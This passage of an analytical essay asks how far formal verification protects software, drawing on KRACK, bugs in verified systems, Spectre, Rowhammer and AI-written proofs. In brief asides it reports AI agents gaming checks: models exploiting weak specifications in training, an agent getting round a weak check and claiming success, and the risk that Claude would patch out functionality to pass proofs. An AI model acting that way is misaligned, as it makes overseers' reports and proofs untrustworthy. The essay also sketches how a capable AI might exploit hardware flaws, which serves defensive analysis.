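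Since the mistake was in the Wi-Fi standard, a programmer who followed the standard perfectly would probably have written a vulnerable program. Vanhoef found the mistake while rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code for another paper. He noticed the line that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

Calling KRACK a failure of formal verification in the strict sense would be unfair. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes the 2005 argument for the handshake as "proof sketches", and that argument was about a design, not a program. But a machine check would not have helped, because both properties were true.

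A better proof did help. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued informally that certain changes would stop the attack, and the IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different change. In 2018 the two researchers found ways around both. Cremers and his colleagues then built a model that included key installation, repeated messages and power-saving sleep mode. Without countermeasures, the model reproduced KRACK. They proved that with certain later countermeasures the attacker cannot learn the keys, even if the attacker can exploit repeated counters. Earlier models had usually ruled out that kind of exploit by assuming perfect cryptography.

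A reader can check a specification by writing down the worst outcome and looking for the line that forbids it. A cruder check is to sabotage the program and see whether it still passes verification.

### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues used sabotage as one of several methods. A distributed system is a group of computers that keep copies of the same data and act as a single server. The researchers examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and the specifications, and tested the systems with a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network messages and interrupted writes to disk. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They spent more than eight months on this and searched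 specifically for bugs in the protocols, the complicated rules that keep the computers' copies consistent.

They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Shim layer*, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside one command |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carries out the same request twice would still pass |
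| Proof tools | 3 | The build tool reported every program as verified |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The hidden commands are the clearest example of a vulnerability. Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check whether a client's data contained those characters. A client could therefore put a second command inside the data of the first, and the proved part would execute both correctly. Another bug in Verdi could destroy data because the server erased its old saved copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps left no saved copy.

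The sabotage worked on IronFleet. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the code that recognises repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. In a bank's system, this could mean paying a bill twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include handling each request exactly once. They may well be right about the definition, but someone who buys a "verified" server is unlikely to have checked what it covers.

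One of the eleven shim-layer bugs is harder to classify than the others because it was in a function that came from proved code. If one of Verdi's computers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another could crash while working out which requests the first had missed. The function would have given the right answer on a machine with unlimited memory. Proved code can therefore still have bugs, because the proof may not cover running out of memory or time.

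The bugs occurred in specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools that typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved parts, had no shim-layer bugs. The researchers also built automatic tests for these components, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

For comparison, the researchers looked at a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Twelve of the 555 bugs they counted were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems have many more features and users, and the three proved prototypes are a small sample. Even so, finding no protocol bugs in the prototypes after months of searching is impressive. Their explanation is that a proved component can go wrong only if there is a mistake in the code and another in the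 specification or the tools that happens to hide it.

Similar bugs turned up recently in software that people use. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs, nine of them in unproved code. One, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in a part of the messaging app Signal that protects against quantum computers. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen, the maker of libcrux, acknowledges bugs in a fallback routine and in an unproved wrapper, but maintains that nobody has found one in the verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, disputes this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026).

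The dispute is too bitter for either side to be neutral, but both agree that there were bugs just outside what the proofs covered. A customer can avoid much of the argument by asking for a list of the files with proofs and the property proved for each.

### Hardware that does more than the model

A proof about a program usually assumes that memory keeps what the program stores in it, and that the processor does nothing that matters beyond carrying out the instructions. Rowhammer violates the first assumption, and Spectre violates the second.

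Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits the way processors save time by guessing. Suppose a routine reads entry i of a table only if i is less than the table's length. If the length is slow to arrive from memory, the processor guesses that i is small enough and reads the entry in advance. If the guess was wrong, the processor throws the result away, but the read has already changed the contents of the *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. By timing their own program's reads, attackers can find out what is in the cache and sometimes work out a secret that the processor should never have read. The routine's length check is correct, and so is a proof that the program never reads past the end of the table, but the proof uses a model of the processor that leaves out both the guessing and the cache.

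seL4's confidentiality theorem covers what one program can read from another, but its developers acknowledge that it does not cover what a program can infer from how long operations take. They have worked on a remedy called *time protection*, in which the kernel divides up the caches or clears them when it switches between domains. This works only if the processor lets the kernel clear everything that could hold traces of a domain's activity, and they found that common processors do not.

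Unlike Spectre, which can only leak data, Rowhammer can change it. Each bit in a memory chip is a tiny electric charge that drains away, so the computer has to refresh it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Rowhammer reads one row of the chip over and over, and each read drains a little extra charge from the rows beside it. Enough reads before the next refresh can flip a bit in those rows.

An ordinary program with no special permissions can do this. *FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier researchers used it to flip bits in the tables that record which memory each program may use. seL4 relies on such tables to keep programs apart. A flipped bit in the wrong place could give a program access that the kernel never granted, even though the kernel made no mistake.

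### Do hardware attacks transfer?

The assumption about hardware is fairly safe in practice if hardware attacks transfer between machines as poorly as the commenter replying to Ruthenis argued. Earlier tests could not settle whether they do, because researchers tried the attacks on small numbers of machines or memory modules, and experts often adjusted the attack to each one. The share found vulnerable ranged from 18% to 100%.

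Heckel and colleagues put five tools for working out how a computer arranges its memory, and seven for attacking it, onto a USB stick that ran them automatically, so that no expert was needed to run them. They gave out thousands of sticks at conferences and other events and also offered the software online. In six months they received 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers.

The tools worked out the memory arrangement in 453 of the 1,006 sets and flipped bits in 126 (12.5%). Together, they succeeded on 93 of the 822 computers (11.3%), so the commenter was right that the attacks transfer poorly. Nearly all the tools worked mainly on Intel processors, and few worked on more than one generation of memory.

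How reassuring this is depends on the attacker's goal. An AI that wants computing power from anywhere could expect to flip bits on about 1,100 of 10,000 similar computers, which is plenty, but if it has to get into one particular computer, it has about a one-in-nine chance, at least with these tools.

The 11.3% may be too high for a real attack. The USB stick started the computer with a memory setting that the best tools need and that an attacker would not normally have without elevated permissions. Flipping a bit is also only the first step of a break-in, because the attacker needs to flip a useful one. But the figure may also be too low. In *Rowhammer in the Wild*, a talk about the study, the researchers call their result a lower bound, because the tools' preconditions failed on about half the systems. They also list advances from the preceding year, including the first reliable exploit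 for DDR5, the newest common type of memory. Another attack runs in JavaScript, the language of web pages, on current DDR4 systems, and a third gets around the error correction that some DDR4 systems have.

Heckel and colleagues think better techniques could raise the share of vulnerable systems to between 20% and 40%. One of the two main obstacles they identify is working out each machine's undocumented memory arrangement. AI is getting better at tedious, checkable work like this, so the claim that attacks transfer poorly may not hold for long.

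Spectre and Rowhammer usually require the attacker to run a program on the same hardware as the victim. Web browsers and rented servers routinely let strangers do that. A controller that runs only its owner's software does not, so the assumption about hardware is much safer there.

### The flaw beneath a verified ZIP program

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the original account on kirancodes.me, gives the exact locations of the two bugs in the compression program lean-zip. Before giving the code to a Claude agent in April 2026, the researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not stop early on seeing that the program was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours.

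The more serious bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the code that supports every Lean program as it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, the sum wraps round to 0 at 2^64, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the largest possible value, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may read far more than that into them. This is the same kind of mistake as the wrapped length check in the badge printer, but it was in the trusted base of every Lean 4 program, including those with flawless proofs.

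The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which had no proofs. The code didn't check the size given in the file, so a 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The headline theorem guarantees that if lean-zip compresses any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompresses the result, the original data comes back. It doesn't cover files that lean-zip never compressed, which are what an attacker would send. Yet the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The agent attributed this to Lean's type system, the rules that the language imposes on every program written in it. So the choice of language probably did more than the theorem to protect users from memory errors.

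Tools can also fail before the program ever runs. Of the three tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, two combined to produce a false report of success. IronFleet's distribution included a prover, the program that does the logical work, with incompatible libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The build tool stopped reading the output before it reached the crash message, and reported success. It would have done the same for any program, even one whose specification was a contradiction. The verifier's logical core had no such bug, and a simple test, giving the tools something false and checking that they reject it, would have exposed the problem.

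Some projects translate a program into another language and prove properties of the translation. If the translator makes a mistake, the proof is valid but applies to a different program. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, argues that this happens in hax, which uses 35 phases to prepare libcrux's code for proof. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) also lists "unsound axioms" among the problems in these projects. An *axiom* is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything. Lean and several similar languages can print the axioms on which a theorem depends, so a buyer can reasonably ask to see them.

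### Where the tests found nothing

The Csmith study is the best evidence that proof does more than move bugs from one place to another, though these cases might suggest otherwise. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the makers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

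That includes CompCert, the compiler with a proof, although they found no bugs in the last version they tested. In earlier versions they found six mistranslations, all in the *front end*, which reads the programmer's text and had no proof at the time. They also found two bugs caused by a limit missing from the model of the processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the processor allows only 16 bits for it, so the lowest possible value is −32,768. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so the mistake did not go unnoticed.

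After these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front end's trickier work. The researchers had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in the *middle end*, the part of a compiler that rearranges a program to make it faster. They found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers but none in CompCert, whose middle end has a proof. Csmith did not generate some features of C, such as recursion and floating-point numbers, and random tests don't search the way an intelligent adversary would. But the same tests found hundreds of bugs in the compilers without a proof.

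### Safe data from a trusted website

A proof can be right, with correct tools and perfect hardware, and still fail to protect a program whose surroundings break its conditions. Saxe gives an example. Suppose someone has proved that, for every piece of data, if the data is safe, then executing it cannot read secrets, change protected files or gain extra privileges. A program that relies on this guarantee has two steps:

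1. Download data from trusted websites.
2. Execute the data.

Now suppose an attacker takes over one of the websites, perhaps with a stolen password, and replaces the data. The theorem is that the program keeps its secrets if data from the trusted websites is safe. That assumption is now false, so the program may leak its secrets even though the theorem is still true. The programmer needed safe data but settled for data from trusted websites, which is safe only if other people's computers are secure.

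One fix is to check the data before executing it, so that the user no longer has to trust the website. If the data is itself a program, Rice's theorem means that a check strict enough to stop every unsafe download will also reject some harmless ones. Another fix is to require the website's digital signature. This stops someone who tampers with the data in transit, but not an attacker who also controls the website's signing key.

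The strongest repair is to prove a theorem without the condition, so that no data, safe or unsafe, can reach the secrets. This is roughly what protected the helicopter from its own camera software, because seL4's theorems don't assume that the programs running on top of it are harmless. But this only works for data that never needs to touch anything important. A software update has to change protected files, so someone has to decide whose updates to accept, and they can't settle that by proving a theorem.

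### When it helps to move the attacker

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects to proposals for proving an AI safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. He argues that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Similarly, when ordinary software is proven secure, attackers have to target the proof's assumptions instead of the code. This can still be a large gain if the assumptions are easier to defend than the code.

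The parts a proof leaves out are easier to defend if they are few and simple enough to test. Defenders of the three distributed systems could concentrate on a few hundred lines of code instead of tens of thousands, and automatic tests would have caught most of the bugs. A proof also helps if it forces the attacker to obtain something scarce. An AI in a distant data centre cannot use KRACK unless it controls a radio near the victim, and it cannot use Rowhammer on a machine that never runs its code.

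The gain is small if strangers can break an assumption with little effort, as with the trusted website. Assumptions that many systems share are also dangerous, because one discovery makes all those systems vulnerable. The Wi-Fi standard and Lean's runtime are examples, though a single repair to the runtime also helps every Lean program that adopts it.

A capable AI could go through a system's assumptions more patiently than any human team, applying Vanhoef's question to every line. A reader commenting on LWN's *Firefox* (2026) argues that language models are good at finding what amount to mistakes in a specification, because they can detect when a program does something no human is likely to have intended. If so, defenders can use the same ability before they release the software. Defenders also have the advantage of knowing what they intended, as long as somebody has written it down.

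A pump controller might run seL4 on its own chip, accept a dozen kinds of message and never run anyone else's code. To break in through its software, an attacker would have to find a mistake in the few hundred lines of code that read those messages, in the permissions or in the pump program itself, and the owner could realistically examine all of them closely. An office laptop with the same kernel would still take in data from strangers through its browser, email program and frequent updates. On the laptop, the proof might limit how far an intruder got, but it would do little to prevent the initial break-in.

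## Estimating how much software can be verified

Most systems in use are more like the office laptop than the pump controller, and hardly any of their code has a machine-checked security proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) lists kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorisation systems as the components that verification protects today, while the software around them ships without it. The claim that people could verify most software is therefore a forecast. Whether it comes true depends mainly on cost and on whether anyone can write down what the software should do.

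### What has a proof now

The most widely used proofs are in cryptographic libraries. SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) proved that 16,700 lines of SymCrypt code written in Rust compute what the published standards prescribe. Some of those lines are experimental, and most of SymCrypt's algorithms are still in C and assembly, which these proofs don't cover. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces an initial release that covers only ML-KEM and SHA-3, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of data.

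Apple also used proofs to verify code in corecrypto, the cryptographic library on its phones and computers. AppleInsider reports that Apple turned to proofs because testing had missed flaws in its new post-quantum code. The proofs cover two algorithms, according to Reinhardt.

The most ambitious result came from Google DeepMind in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the machine code of the unmodified library. They are 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust.

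| Software | What has a proof | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | About 10,000 lines, on certain chips | A few safety-critical products |
| CompCert compiler | Its translation of most of C | A few safety-critical products |
| SymCrypt | SHA-3, ML-KEM and some experimental code | Windows, Azure Linux |
| corecrypto | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Apple devices |
| libsignal | Its key exchange and message encryption | Signal |
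| Cedar | A mathematical model of the program | Amazon's cloud, Cloudflare, MongoDB |

Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what in a cloud service. Tan notes that Amazon tests whether the Rust program people use matches the model in the proof. These tests are very thorough, but they don't prove that the two match.

The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines and the Chrome browser about 50 million. 16,700 verified lines would be about 0.02% of the code in those two programs alone, and even a million would be only about 1%. Rough guesses for all the world's software start at hundreds of billions of lines. If people had verified ten million, which is probably an overestimate, that would be at most 0.01%.

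Counting devices gives a very different impression of how much software is verified. Reinhardt's article opens with the claim that 2.5 billion devices now run verified code, which is the number of active devices Apple reports with corecrypto on them. The proofs cover two algorithms on each device and none of the code that opens a photo from a stranger, so the count doesn't show that most phones are secure.

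### The $16 billion estimate

Cost estimates usually start with seL4, whose proof took about 20 person-years. At about $400 a line, verifying its 10,000 lines cost $4 million, or $200,000 per person-year. Linux is 4,000 times as long, so verifying it at the same rate would cost $16 billion, which a big technology company could afford.

The real cost could be far higher, because effort seems to grow faster than program size. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay for funders of security work, concludes from the little data available that effort grows roughly with the square of the number of lines. This is plausible if any part of a program can affect any other. Ten routines that share data form 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, and twenty form 190. Linux, with 4,000 times as many lines as seL4, would then take 16 million times as much effort, or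 320 million person-years, at a cost of $64 trillion.

The evidence that the cost of verification grows with the square of a program's length is thin, and part of it comes from seL4 itself. But if the cost does grow that way, splitting a program into k parts that can't interfere with each other divides the cost by k. Each part has n/k of the program's n lines, so the total falls from n² to k × (n/k)² = n²/k. With k = 4,000, the $64 trillion falls to $16 billion, which matches the linear estimate. The linear estimate is therefore right for a Linux made of 4,000 separate pieces, each the size of seL4, but in the real Linux, code in one part of the kernel can generally write to the memory of any other part.

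For other reasons, $16 billion could be much too high. The seL4 team was developing its methods as it worked, and estimated that it could do the proof again in 8 person-years. Much of Linux is drivers, the programs that operate particular devices, and any one computer uses only a few of them. The biggest change since the seL4 proof is that AI can write proofs.

Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM early in their project. Now an agent takes about a week to specify, write and verify a whole additional algorithm, and people spend a few days reviewing the result. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a proof about a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts. The proof took Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without Claude.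 *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on AI agents that write security software together with its proofs, estimates that the cost has fallen by a factor of roughly 20 to 40.

These estimates range from about 4 to 40, and none comes from a controlled comparison. Even the largest doesn't settle the dispute about scale. Dividing by 40 cuts the cost of verifying Linux to $400 million if cost grows linearly with the size of the code, but only to $1.6 trillion if it grows with the square of the size.

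The essay on cyber resilience also estimates how large a program people could verify with 7,500 person-years of work, which is one estimate of the effort that had gone into writing Linux by 2008. If the effort of verification grows with the square of a program's length, AI that makes the work 100 times faster only makes the largest feasible program 10 times longer, raising the limit from on the order of 100,000 lines to about a million. Verifying all of Linux in the same number of person-years would require a speed-up of about 43,000 times.

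The essay therefore recommends starting with small programs that are used almost everywhere, such as the database SQLite (156,000 lines), the download library libcurl (149,000) and the compression library zlib (55,000). It predicted that AI would make the work only 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years unless there was a major effort. That estimate already looks too low.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

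In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries. They avoided writing specifications, one of the largest parts of the work, by using existing tests.

A fuzzer needs a *harness*, a short program that takes the fuzzer's random bytes and passes them to the library. OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software, already had harnesses for all the libraries in the study. The fullest independent account of what happened next is by Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*:

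1. The researchers compile the library and one harness into a single program. They include extra checks that make the program crash if it touches memory it shouldn't, instead of carrying on with corrupted data.
2. A tool combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem: for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, the new name for Coq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
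4. If Claude finds a bug that makes the theorem false, it patches the library. The tool generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

In step 4, the AI could cheat by patching out a program's functionality, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change.

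Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points. An entry point is the function in a harness that the fuzzer calls with its input. Each harness has one entry point, and some libraries had more than one harness. Each proof covers every possible input below the size limit, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude also found hundreds of bugs. Some of them need inputs of tens of megabytes to trigger, and fuzzers are unlikely to find those because they mostly try small inputs.

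The proofs are very long. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines in total, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is 33 lines of proof per instruction, whereas seL4 needed 23 per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at only 8 times the length of the compiler. Nobody has to read such proofs, but the computing costs money, and Lim and colleagues list the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) among the things that must come down before verification becomes routine.

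Harnesses can also test more than whether a program crashes. Some compress data, decompress it and fail if the result differs from the original, so a proof that such a harness never fails also covers that property. OpenNET reports that Claude went further with the Linux kernel's version of zlib, proving that it follows the published standard for its data format.

### What the 239 proofs leave out

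The theorems are about programs for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers or desktop computers use. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm chips. Each program in the study runs a single thread, meaning it does one thing at a time, and contains all its library code in one file, including a C library called musl. Most people's programs load their C library separately, and they use glibc, which is more complex than musl.

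That difference is bigger than it sounds. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt by two security firms to prove similar theorems for x86. Glibc's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions on x86, compared with 14 in musl's version for RISC-V. The firms' first published proof covers a complete run of an x86 program with glibc, but assumes that the processor matches the one in their test machine.

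Other proofs already overcome some of these limits. The libsignal proofs are for 64-bit Arm. *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes a 1,053-line x86 program that AI agents wrote for a children's counting game, with one theorem that covers everything it prints on up to 64 threads. The program also ran faster than the best human-written version. But it is tiny and has a very simple specification, and none of these proofs overcomes all the limits at once for a large library.

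Each theorem covers only what the harness does, and this is the hardest limit to get past. Lim and colleagues give an invented but typical example of a library with routines to open a data stream, read from it and close it. The harness opens a stream, reads from it once, taking up to 64 bytes, and closes it. Claude could correctly prove that this sequence never crashes.

Now suppose a program reads from a 64-byte stream twice, requesting 40 bytes each time. The first read leaves 24 bytes, so the library should reduce the second request to 24. Instead, it mistakenly compares the request with the length of the whole stream and, because 40 is less than 64, copies 40 bytes. The last 16 come from whatever lies next to the stream in memory, much as in Heartbleed. The program used the library as its makers intended, but the theorem doesn't apply because the harness never reads twice.

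Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness that treats its input as a list of instructions and can make any legal sequence of calls. It has to exclude illegal ones, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash would then be the caller's fault. They have built such harnesses for 29 libraries. Proving them is much harder, because the sequences can be any length and each call depends on what the earlier ones did, so they released the harnesses as an open challenge.

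A company that uses one of the 123 libraries therefore has good reason to install the patches, whatever chip it uses, but it can't conclude that a proof covers its own copy.

### Cheaper than a full proof

People who can't afford to verify a whole system have several cheaper options, and they can combine them:

| Option | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Write new code in a memory-safe language | Nearly all memory errors | Wrong or missing rules |
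| Have AI rewrite old code in such a language | The same, in existing programs | Errors the AI copied or introduced |
| Isolate the parts of a system | An intruder's way from one part to the next | Damage inside the first part, and bugs in the isolating code |
| Prove a small core | Violations of the proved property | Bugs everywhere else |

The essay on cyber resilience attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory errors. Figures like this come from large programs in C and C++, so a website in Python, which is already memory-safe, would gain little from eliminating these errors. In Rust, the compiler rejects code that could break the memory rules, except in sections the programmer marks as unsafe. Researchers have proved the rules sound but haven't verified the compiler that enforces them.

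If a rewrite removes 70 of a C program's 100 vulnerabilities, an attacker still has the other 30, which may be harder for both attackers and defenders to find. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about programs that violate their own unwritten rules, as Saxe's medical database does when it shows records to nurse practitioners. Automated tools rarely detect such bugs. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

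Rust also makes a later proof easier. When one part of a Rust program can change a piece of data, no other part can use that data at the same time. This rule lets the tool that Ho and colleagues use translate most Rust code into ordinary mathematical functions. They then don't have to prove anything about which parts of the program share memory, which is a large part of the work of verifying C code.

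AI could make it practical to rewrite old programs, but somebody has to check that the new version does the same as the old one. As part of the Anthropic study, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language. OpenNET reports that it matched the standard interpreter on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and that the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases. Running both versions on the same inputs is a good way to catch mistakes in a rewrite, but it can't catch mistakes that were already in the original. For example, a perfect copy of the medical database would still show the records to the wrong people.

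Isolation is attractive because the code that enforces it can be quite small. Amazon's Firecracker, which keeps cloud customers' programs apart, has about 50,000 lines, five times as many as seL4. If effort grows with the square of code size, verifying Firecracker would take 25 times as much work, or 500 person-years. AI that reduced the work by a factor of 40 would bring that down to about 13 person-years. But Firecracker relies on KVM, a part of Linux with another 150,000 lines, and a bug elsewhere in the Linux kernel could still let an intruder through.

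*Keel* (2026) is an example of a proved core inside a large unproved system. Linux lets programs load small pieces of code into the kernel, which must first make sure the code is safe. One way is to demand a certificate, which is a proof of safety that the kernel can check quickly. An attacker might send a malformed certificate, so the checker needs to be correct. Keel is a checker with its own proof of correctness. Its developers gave about 64 million damaged certificates to Keel and to an unproved checker. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the same tests exposed five bugs in the unproved checker. Keel makes one way of attacking Linux much harder but leaves the rest of the system as vulnerable as before.

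### Software that nobody has specified

Cryptography was an obvious place to start because somebody has already published exactly what the programs should compute. ML-KEM, for instance, often needs the remainder when a number is divided by 3,329. Division is slow, so a simplified routine from Ho and colleagues multiplies the number by 1,290,168, divides by 2^32 (which is easy for a computer) and rounds down. It then multiplies the result by 3,329 and subtracts that from the original number. For 5,000, the rounding gives 1 and the subtraction leaves 1,671, the correct remainder.

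The one-line specification requires the result to be the remainder of x for every x below 6,658. If the programmer had rounded the constant the other way, to 1,290,167, the routine would be wrong only when x is 3,329. A proof would expose this mistake, as it would the one in the badge printer's length check.

Most programs have no such standard. Python has a manual, but it gives little detail on odd cases, so in practice the behavior of CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code, defines the language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) therefore had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the real program and prove theorems about it. By November the agents had covered 16% of CPython in 613,318 lines of Lean. They also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them on bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or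 corrupt its memory.

This is impressive progress on a large, untidy program. But to turn an exact copy of the program's behavior into a specification of what it should do, somebody still had to decide which of the odd cases were bugs.

AI can also help write specifications, though the results need careful reading. Tan trained models to write programs with proofs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification. Their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because they learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the tasks. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and changed the training, the score on a cleaner set rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports defects that remained after proof, including an encoder that was correct for only one choice of settings. It also reports that an agent got around a weak check and claimed success.

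Specifications also go out of date. Every new feature needs a new theorem and may break old proofs. Ho and colleagues found that agents now do much of the tedious work of repairing proofs when the code changes, so this obstacle is shrinking. It is shrinking less for companies that change their rules often without writing them down.

Drivers are also difficult because specifying one requires a description of how the device behaves, which its maker may never have published or may have got wrong. Programs that do several things at once are hard to reason about too, which is why the multi-core version of seL4 still has no proof. Old business software can be even harder to verify. Many banks and governments rely on COBOL, a language from 1959 with many incompatible versions. Researchers tried to define it mathematically in the 1990s but covered only 40% of it.

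A proof only helps if people install the verified software. The essay on cyber resilience gives the example of miTLS, a verified program for secure web connections that took about ten years to develop. Few people use it, partly because they would have to rewrite their own programs to use it. Operators of water plants and power grids hesitate to install even urgent patches, so they are unlikely to replace a working controller with a verified one.

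The total amount of software keeps growing. In October 2025 GitHub, where many programmers store their code, planned to expand its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it was designing for a thirtyfold expansion. If the amount of verified code grows tenfold while all code grows thirtyfold, the verified share falls by two thirds. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) warns that AI-generated code can spread vulnerable software at scale. The experts consulted for the paper ranked research on getting AI to write secure code fifth in importance among ways to improve AI security, and formal verification of security properties ninth.

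But new code is also the easiest to verify, because its author can choose a suitable language and design the code with the proof in mind. If asked, an AI that writes a program can write the specification and the proof at the same time.

### Kleppmann's forecast

Kleppmann, a computer scientist known for his work on distributed systems, predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification an ordinary part of programming. His argument is mainly economic. For most systems, bugs cost less than proving their absence, and users bear much of the cost of the bugs instead of developers. Perhaps a few hundred people could write such proofs. If AI makes proofs cheap, many more programs become worth verifying, and AI-written code gives people a new reason to want proofs.

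Suppose a program of 10,000 lines has a 1% chance each year of a bug that costs its owner $1 million. Over ten years, the expected loss is about $100,000. At $400 a line, a proof would cost $4 million, far more than the expected loss. If the price fell fortyfold to $10 a line, the proof would cost $100,000 and roughly break even. If AI also made attacks more likely and raised the chance to 5% a year, the expected loss would be about $500,000, and the $100,000 proof would be worth buying.

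Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further than Kleppmann and presents proof as the way to end an otherwise endless race to find and patch bugs. Galois has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it has long sold formal methods, but it concedes that existing tools are fragmented and hard to use at scale.

The most common reply is that proofs were only half of the problem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, asked an AI model to formalise another Anthropic product and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct. Some readers had taken the case to mean that anyone could now verify software by asking. Tolmach and Klaus think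 the bottleneck is now choosing the specification and the model, which somebody still has to do. Lim and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the missed second read.

Kleppmann anticipated this reply. He expected the difficulty to move to specifications, but thought that would still be progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. This is true of a compression library or a cipher, but less clear for a hospital's records system, where the hard part is getting several departments to agree on who may see what.

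A year later, the technical half of his forecast looks right and perhaps too cautious. He thought proof-writing might become fully automatic within a few years, and agents have already written the proofs for libsignal on their own, once people had approved the specifications. There is much less evidence that ordinary programmers have changed their habits, which he suspected would take longer. Proofs are likely to spread first through cryptography, file formats, isolation and other code with a clear job and many users. An AI that attacked in the next year or two would mostly face software installed before proofs became easy to produce.

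## Testing how well AI finds flaws in secured software

Some software is well defended even without a proof. Browsers, operating systems and popular libraries have had years of fuzzing, expert review and cash rewards for reported flaws. An AI that finds serious flaws in these programs will probably find them in ordinary software too, so results on well-defended programs are the most useful for judging a capable attacker.

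### What makes a result convincing

A test is most convincing when the AI finds a previously unknown flaw in the current version of maintained software and the maintainers confirm it. Known flaws are weaker evidence because they may have been in the model's training data. Anthropic ran into this problem when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, found a high percentage of the known flaws in old versions of Firefox. The researchers couldn't tell how many of those flaws were in the training data, so they tested the model on the current version, where any flaw it found would be new.

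A useful report also gives the severity of the flaws, the cost of the search and the number of false alarms. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions (pieces of a program that each do one job) and 100 of them contain a vulnerability. If a model flags all 100 but also flags 10% of the safe functions, it will raise 10,090 alarms, and about 99% of them will be false. Such a list is nearly useless to a maintainer and not much more useful to an attacker.

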